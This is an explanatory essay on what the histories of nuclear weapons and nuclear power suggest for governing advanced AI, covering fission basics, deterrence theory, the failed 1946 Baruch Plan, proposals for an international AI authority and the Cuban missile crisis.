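# Nuclear weapons and nuclear power as precedents for AI: arms control, deterrence and the environmental cost of anti-nuclear fear

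## Two nuclear technologies and the two lessons drawn from them

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations both use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The United States dropped two fission bombs on Japan in August 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though nine countries now have them. The first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s, and nuclear power now supplies a little under a tenth of the world's electricity.

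Since 2023, people arguing about how to govern advanced AI (the most capable AI systems and their expected successors) have drawn on the histories of both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some conclude from the weapons that humanity can govern a technology able to destroy it, while others conclude from the power stations that fear of a useful technology can do more damage than the technology itself. Readers need a little physics, some Cold War vocabulary and a rough idea of how an electricity grid works to judge either conclusion.

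### Fission, bombs and reactors

A few kinds of heavy nucleus split when a neutron hits them. The only one that occurs in nature in useful amounts is uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that seldom splits. Each fission releases tens of millions of times more energy than burning an atom of carbon, plus two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Physicists describe it with a multiplication factor, $k$, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. When $k$ is below 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows as $k^n$ over $n$ generations.

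Bomb designers push $k$ as far above 1 as they can. With $k$ near 2, about eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and each doubling takes around a hundredth of a microsecond. The full reaction takes less than a microsecond and releases somewhat more energy than the Hiroshima bomb did. But the core blows itself apart during the reaction, and most of the energy comes out in the last few doublings. So designers use nearly pure fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction), drive it together with conventional explosives, and surround it with heavy metal to hold it in place a moment longer.

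A power reactor keeps $k$ at 1, with fuel that is typically 3 to 5% uranium-235. Fast neutrons cannot sustain a chain reaction in fuel this dilute, so the reactor needs a material, usually ordinary water, to slow them down. Slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, but slowing them also makes each generation last thousands of times longer than in a bomb. If the reaction runs away, the fuel heats up and melts or flies apart when only a tiny fraction of its atoms have split. A reactor therefore cannot explode like a bomb, however badly its operators run it.

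Operators can control a reactor in ordinary use because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late, seconds or even a minute after the nucleus splits. They keep the reactor in a state where the chain reaction would die out without these delayed neutrons, so power rises and falls slowly enough to be regulated with neutron-absorbing control rods. The operators at Chernobyl lost that margin in 1986, and the power shot up within seconds. The explosion tore the reactor open and spread radioactive material across much of Europe, but it was far weaker than a nuclear weapon.

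The other danger is leftover heat. Fission fragments keep decaying after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that has just shut down still produces 6 or 7% of its full-power heat. If the cooling fails, the fuel melts, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium will not work in most power reactors or in any bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges so that the heavier atoms drift outward. The same kind of machine can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, and the amount of enrichment work each requires makes it hard to allow one while preventing the other.

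Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to get rid of about 825 atoms of uranium-238. To go from there to 90%, a typical grade for weapons, it has to get rid of only about 167 more. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 on the way. Allowing for that, roughly two-thirds of the separation work is over by the time the uranium reaches 4%.)

The second route to a bomb is plutonium. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron and turns, within days, into plutonium-239, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. A large power reactor makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is usable in a bomb, though less suitable than plutonium from a reactor run specially to make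 it. Extracting it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel requires dissolving the fuel and separating out the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

A reactor without an enrichment or reprocessing plant is therefore a fairly small step toward a weapon. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that American policy relies on this through arrangements with nearly 50 countries, whose governments receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich their own. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially and puts the plutonium back into power reactors, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so the paper goes too far when it describes bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. The distinction between civil and military use is real, but parts of the fuel industry can serve both, so the IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting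 and inspections, to detect anyone diverting civilian material to weapons.

### Deterrence, arms control and verification

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It requires both weapons and credibility, because the attacker has to believe that the victim would respond. Between nuclear powers, the hard part is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines are good for this because an enemy cannot easily find them. When both sides have enough second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even if struck first, which is called mutual assured destruction.

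Arms control means agreements that limit the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. Rivals sign these agreements without trusting each other, because each may fear an accident, a surprise attack or the spread of weapons to third countries more than it values another thousand warheads.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, ties the success of nuclear limits to the fact that missiles and bombs are physical objects that other people can count. Limits appeared where each side could see what the other was doing. Kissinger and Allison doubted that AI would be as easy to observe.

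### What runs when a reactor stops

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so a grid operator has to match supply to demand continuously. In most systems, the operator calls on plants in a sequence called the merit order, roughly from lowest to highest running cost. Wind and solar come first because they burn no fuel. Nuclear comes next because its fuel is cheap. Reactors are also expensive to build, so owners run them at full power whenever they can. Coal and gas plants, whose fuel costs more for each extra hour of running, meet the remaining demand.

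An invented hour with 30 gigawatts of demand shows what follows when 2 gigawatts of reactors close.

| Source | Available before closure (GW) | Running before (GW) | Running after (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nuclear | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Coal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gas | 12 | 7 | 9 |

When a reactor closes, plants that burn fuel replace its electricity because they have spare capacity, while wind farms can't raise their output to compensate. This replacement generation comes from gas or coal, depending on which has capacity to spare. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing that adds roughly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if the fuel is gas and nearly 8 million if it is coal. Coal also adds far more fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and cause most deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution.

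Losing a reactor does not always raise emissions. On a windy night with low demand, operators may be turning wind farms down, in which case the loss adds no emissions. A neighbouring country may export more power, and the effect then depends on what its plants burn. Over several years, a government that closes reactors may also subsidise new wind and solar, and total emissions may fall despite the closures.

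Judging whether the closure did any harm in that last case requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a country closes reactors over a decade and its annual emissions fall by 30 million tonnes. If it would have built the same wind farms anyway, and emissions would have fallen by 50 million tonnes with the reactors still running, then annual emissions are 20 million tonnes higher because of the closures. If it built the wind farms only because the reactors were closing, the increase is smaller and may be zero.

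Researchers can't observe what would have happened with the missing reactors running, so they either simulate the grid with those reactors included or compare places and periods that lost reactors with similar ones that did not. Much of the disagreement about how much harm closing reactors causes is over how to make this estimate.

### The lesson from the weapons

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

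That sentence ranks a danger but contains no claim about how well anyone has handled nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, added one in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that future AI would need the same level of effort.

Eight days earlier, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance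 with safety standards and restrict deployment.

This is much more than the real IAEA can do. The agency checks that nuclear material stays where governments have declared it, but has no power to decide which reactors a country may switch on. National bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do that kind of licensing. Klyman and Piliero note that Altman has also suggested the commission as a model.

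Altman raised the idea of an IAEA-like body again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in September 2025 that nuclear arms control was a case of states rising to the challenge of a destabilising technology, as Gov Business Journal reported. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, also counts nuclear weapons among the global risks that humanity has already governed. But the American representative at the September 2025 Council session rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

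People who draw this lesson disagree about what worked. Hendrycks credits cooperation, while Kissinger and Allison give much of the credit to deterrence and see treaties as a supplement once both superpowers had accepted that neither could win. Kissinger and Allison dismiss proposals to pause or abolish AI, or to put it under a global authority, as repeats of nuclear-era plans that failed because no great power would give up that much sovereignty. In the longer run, they too want an agency comparable to the IAEA.

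The lesson holds only if the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 mostly because of deliberate action. The absence of war is not enough to show this. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since Hiroshima, the probability of getting through all 81 years without one would still be about 44%, so survival is compatible with a risk that no one would knowingly accept. The evidence has to come from how close individual crises came to nuclear war and what stopped them.

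The treaties and inspections also need to have changed what governments did, not just recorded what they already intended. Judging this means asking whether rivals accepted limits that hurt them, whether inspectors caught violations, and how much of the credit belongs to the difficulty of making fissile material, which critics say has no equivalent in AI.

### The lesson from the power stations

Guterres has lately cited nuclear power, as well as nuclear weapons, as a precedent for AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he listed nuclear energy, aviation and medicine among the technologies people trust most, and said they had earned that trust because their makers were held to account. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, by contrast, believes regulators stifled nuclear power.

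In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) attacked the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof of it. He wrote that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and called this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. He described fission as a "silver bullet" for virtually unlimited energy without emissions. On AI, he wrote that any slowdown will cost lives, and that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". In a conversation published as a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asked governments to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself.

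Some of Andreessen's history is shaky. Legal scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, especially on clean air, rather than to a campaign against reactors. Richard Nixon's Project Independence, announced in 1973, aimed for energy self-sufficiency by 1980. The figure of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which Andreessen presents as Nixon's plan that year, came from official forecasts of the period. These errors don't undermine the argument, which is about the effects of precaution rather than its origin.

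The economist John Quiggin (2023) made a more damaging reply, that new reactors had barely kept pace with the closure of old ones. Solar power, meanwhile, had gone from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts of new panels a year, close to the combined capacity of all the world's reactors. The comparison overstates solar's contribution, since a gigawatt of panels yields perhaps a fifth of the electricity that a gigawatt of reactors does. But it suggests a rival explanation, that few reactors were built because they cost too much.

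The second lesson holds only if anti-nuclear fear closed or prevented many reactors that would otherwise have made economic sense. Anti-nuclear fear here means public alarm about reactors, radiation or waste, whether or not it is justified. It can also work indirectly, through safety rules that raise costs, so fear and cost are not entirely separate explanations. The lesson also requires that coal and gas filled the gap, and that the deaths and warming from burning them outweigh the accidents that the extra reactors would have caused. The manifesto contains no figures on any of this.

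Applying the lesson to AI also assumes that the risks are comparable. The worst reactor accident is a regional disaster, and economists can compare its harm with that of air pollution. The signatories of the 2023 statement were worried about extinction, and a delay that would look foolish if the worst outcome were a reactor accident may seem reasonable given that risk. Andreessen's manifesto has no estimate of the risk of extinction either; "existential risk" appears in it only as the first entry in a list of names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation.

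## The failed plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Under its plan, an international agency would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The Soviet Union refused, and the arms race went ahead. Some people who want a single international body to build the most powerful AI systems treat the plan as a model, while others cite its failure as evidence that such a body is unattainable. Which view is right depends partly on whether the plan could have succeeded on different terms.

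### Szilard's campaign and the Soviet spies

Physicists tried to hold the technology back before any government had a serious bomb programme. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, heard in January 1939 that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. He asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish if they found that fission released extra neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway that spring, and German scientists who read the results alerted their government.

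Szilard had more success with secrecy after the war began. In 1940 he and Enrico Fermi withheld their finding that very pure graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, and American journals began holding back fission papers by voluntary agreement. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got discouraging results and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But the secrecy also tipped off the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that fission papers had vanished from the American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

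*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI, reports that Katja Grace studied Szilard for the same purpose in 2015 and judged that he had limited or ambiguous success. Grace thought his campaign had probably helped to bring about later censorship and had made physicists more aware of how their research could be used.

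Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, despite its much tighter security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a near copy of it.

Six days after Hiroshima, the Americans also released the Smyth Report, an official account that revealed a good deal about how the Manhattan Project had worked. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was obsessive about secrecy, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set a limit on what people could reveal. He also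 wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

Secrecy was more effective against Americans than against the Soviet Union. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build one. Few people could challenge his estimate, because it rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had predicted in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most. Their prediction was much more accurate, but Truman believed Groves, and expecting a long monopoly gave him less reason to trade it away.

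### How international ownership was supposed to work

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company; Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos; and three industrial executives. They finished in under eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

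The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply, and unanimously rejected it. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so an inspector at a legal plant would have to establish what its owners meant to do with the output. Guarding a single enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want the job, whose rewards they called "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did nothing but police would also fall behind the technology and wouldn't know to look for new kinds of factory. Finally, any country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme.

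Their alternative relied on the fact that every route to a bomb needed uranium, and rich deposits were known in only a few places. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors, and operate power reactors of a type the Authority considered safe.

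International ownership would have reduced what an inspector had to prove. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a government that opened its own mine would break the treaty, whatever it said the uranium was for. The consultants called this a "red light". Other countries would not have to wait for evidence that anyone was building a bomb. A government might be able to hide one mine, but it would have to hide every stage from the mine to the weapon, and the consultants thought it would be impossible to conceal an effort of that size.

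The Authority would have no substantial army, so a government could seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants proposed to deter this with factories instead of warheads, by spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world. If a country seized its share, its rivals would have similar plants within reach, and everyone would start the arms race from roughly the same position.

The plan relied on denatured fuel for its "safe" power reactors, which was a weakness from the start. This fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. Critics attacked the idea within weeks. Groves convened a panel of Manhattan Project scientists, and the State Department then issued a clarification on 9 April. Zaidi and Dafoe call the hope for denatured fuel misguided. They are right about plutonium, but denatured uranium is roughly the low-enriched fuel that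 reactors use today, although most of the work of enriching it to bomb grade is already done.

The plan would also have made the Authority a major producer of electricity. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all nuclear power would have come from an international monopoly.

The consultants designed the timetable to protect American interests. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and explosives last. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the information disclosed during negotiations might save a capable rival at most one of the five years it would need to build a bomb.

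### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He kept the Authority but left more mining and refining to private companies. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them.

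The veto let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann disagreed. They thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would not settle that. They had the better argument. Baruch's clause added little security, and it gave the Soviet delegation a respectable reason to object.

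Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's changes. But the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so the plan put Moscow at that disadvantage before Baruch arrived. He added the condition that the United States would take the last step, giving up its bombs, only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

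Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that nearly reversed the order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs the dangerous plants; control over mines varies | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | Surrendered at a late stage, no date given | Surrendered once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
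| Response to cheating | Other countries act, alone or together | Fixed penalties, no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. The historian David Holloway describes the shift in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's papers. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

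On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko would probably oppose the ban on vetoes in the Security Council. The Soviet Union could veto the plan there, so it never took effect. Talks dragged on, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

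### Could Stalin and Truman have agreed on anything?

Baruch's terms were unfair to the Soviet Union, and some Americans said so at the time. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to disclose information about both before Washington decided whether to continue. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

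Fairer terms would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to do without a bomb, and the evidence suggests he was not. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and it continued throughout the talks. Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb. A recollection from so long afterwards may be unreliable, but it fits the timing. Holloway treats the Soviet concession on inspection as part of an effort to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and doubts it shows that Stalin thought a deal was possible or even desirable.

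Inspection might have been unworkable even with goodwill on both sides. In the late 1940s American planners struggled to choose targets for an attack on the Soviet Union because they knew so little about what was where. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviets had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and sometime pacifist, argued for threatening war. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given the Americans a list of targets, but without a survey they could not have known whether the Soviets were cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to the Soviets like a threat to their survival.

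Mistrust between the American and Soviet governments made agreement harder. In early 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and American officials came to see Soviet policy as expansionist. Truman had lost interest in international control by the middle of the year, about when Baruch gave his speech. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda from then on.

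American domestic politics explains why the United States offered Baruch's plan and why nobody improved it. Byrnes had offended powerful senators by keeping them out of atomic diplomacy, and a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Scientists who might have lobbied for better terms were busy fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected American superiority to last for decades. But domestic politics doesn't explain Stalin's crash programme, so a better-run American process would probably have produced a fairer plan that also failed.

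Truman and the Senate would have accepted only a plan that stopped Stalin's bomb programme, and Stalin would probably have rejected any such plan. A compromise on the order of steps was at least conceivable. In 1948 the Soviet delegation proposed that a ban on the bomb and a system of control take effect simultaneously. But the delegation still called the proposed authority a trust run by the United States, and the two sides were no closer to agreeing on who would own the plants.

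Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. They think it could have succeeded only in a very different world, such as one where the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily equal, or one where Stalin had died in autumn 1945 and more accommodating successors had taken over.

### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Several writers have proposed something like the Atomic Development Authority for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Hatz reports that Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revived the 1946 idea of international control. They accept that countries would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent, but argue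 that some new technologies may need governance on that scale.

ControlAI, the campaign group founded by Miotti, made a related case in *Cold War to Code War* (2024), which presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to the nuclear close calls that followed. ControlAI wants an international organisation to stop the spread of dangerous AI systems, and suggests starting with audits and shared standards to build trust. It also describes the power that countries surrender in arms control as largely symbolic. That is hard to reconcile with the 1946 plan, which would have required Stalin to give up his bomb programme and open a closed country to foreigners.

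The consultants' central idea would work for AI only if AI development depended on a scarce input that an authority could own, and if unauthorised projects were easy to spot. Supporters usually have advanced chips in mind as the input. The authority would also need a workable way to separate dangerous work from everything else. The consultants could leave medicine and research to national governments because those uses needed little bomb material. An AI authority would have a harder time if ordinary business used the same chips and models as the dangerous work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) takes the 1946 failure as a sign that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

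Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson from how far the plan got. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed to give it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb and to a widespread feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. The opening was short, and by 1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegation to pull out of the talks. Secrecy had prevented almost all serious planning before Hiroshima, so people who hope to use a similar moment for AI would do well to prepare a detailed plan beforehand. They may also have to manage without a demonstration of the danger as obvious as Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

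The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) focuses more on the spies. He argues, in Hatz's summary, that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. A developer who postponed safety research until just before building a very powerful system might then have little time to do it. The advice not to wait seems sound, but Los Alamos only partly supports it. The Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb's design in 1945 but still needed four years to build one, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. How long a leader in AI could stay ahead after a leak would similarly depend on whether its rivals lacked ideas or hardware.

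Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is plausible, but 1946 is weak evidence for it. The terms were unfair, but Stalin was also set on having a bomb, so it is unclear whether unfairness alone would have led Moscow to reject the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 locked in the lead of five nuclear powers, yet nearly every country eventually joined. By 1968, however, Moscow was one of the five and had its own lead to protect.

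Every lesson from the episode rests on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock might have changed the result, and advise readers to learn from how people formed beliefs and made decisions rather than from the outcome. That is harder to do for Moscow than for Washington, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and most of the cables Holloway's account uses come from the last three months of 1946, when the plan was already close to failing.

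## Deterrence, the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms

After talks on international ownership failed, the United States and the Soviet Union had only deterrence to rely on. Historians still argue about what prevented a nuclear war during the Cold War. Many people credit deterrence, but the two countries had several close calls. The explanation affects how much to trust a recent plan to handle advanced AI in a similar way.

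### How deterrence is supposed to work

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that weapons deter an attack only if they can survive it. Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research institute whose main client was the US Air Force. Most Western commentators in the 1950s assumed that neither side would dare to attack because both had hydrogen bombs, and he thought they were badly wrong. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if those bombers sat in very strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

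Survival was only one of six requirements on his list. A retaliatory force also had to be affordable and safe to run for years in peacetime, receive the order to strike, have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. President Kennedy took a similar view in a 1961 budget message, saying that enough forces had to survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable losses. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) ranked the message among the most authoritative statements of American policy. The United States put missiles in submarines and concrete silos, and the Soviet Union later did the same.

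A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that compares the nuclear standoff with a race to build advanced AI, makes it clear why survival matters so much. A first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $I$ is the cost of acting, $D$ is the damage from retaliation, and $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Let $I$ be 1 and $D$ be 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the attacker needs a prize worth only about 12. At 50% the figure is 102, and at 10% it is 910. Doubling the damage from retaliation, with $\pi$ still at 90%, raises the threshold only from 12 to 23. A few submarines that nobody can find therefore do far more for deterrence than a lot of extra warheads on exposed airfields.

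The formula sets the value of waiting at zero, which assumes a country that holds its fire won't be attacked. A frightened government may not believe that. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on this problem at RAND, examined whether two rational players could end up fighting because each feared what the other might do out of fear. Weapons that can survive an attack also reduce this danger, since their owner doesn't have to fire first to avoid losing them.

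A deterrent threat must also be credible. An American president might be able to destroy Moscow, but the Soviets could doubt that he would do it over West Berlin if it meant losing New York. Schelling's solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can send ships or put bombers on alert, creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls, without threatening to start one on purpose. If war would be 100 times as bad for the other government as backing down, it should back down once the risk of war passes about 1%. This kind of threat is easier to believe than one of deliberate suicide, but it works only if the danger is real. Leaders who run a 1% risk ten times have a nearly 10% chance of ending up in a war that none of them wanted.

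The people in charge of the weapons also faced what the political scientist Peter Feaver later called the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. Dispersing them and keeping them ready helps with "always", but it gives more people the chance to make a mistake. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* suggested locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. American missile submarines went without comparable codes until the 1990s, because a crew might never receive the code after an attack. The planners wanted forces that, as Schelling put it in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

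### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly began sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to narrow the large American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it had missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet border. Historians disagree about which of Khrushchev's motives mattered more.

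An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October as a "quarantine". The blockade was a good example of Schelling's kind of threat because it put pressure on Khrushchev without an attack but brought the two navies close together.

An American invasion of Cuba would have been more dangerous than Washington knew. Soviet nuclear warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Nearly a hundred of the warheads were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against a landing force.

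The worst day was 27 October. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval and killed the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. American destroyers were also hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line. The US Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The destroyers dropped small practice charges to signal the submarine to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The crew had also lost contact with Moscow, and the Soviet submarines suffered extreme heat and equipment failures (National Security Archive, 2012).

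The best-known account of what happened next is that of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans and die without disgracing the navy. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

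Other versions give Arkhipov a larger part, and they are the origin of the popular story that one man prevented a nuclear war. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a report from a 2002 conference in Havana, Savitsky orders the torpedo ready and Arkhipov tells him that the condition for firing it, a ruptured hull, has not been met. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that two officers could normally have approved a launch, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was on board as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade.

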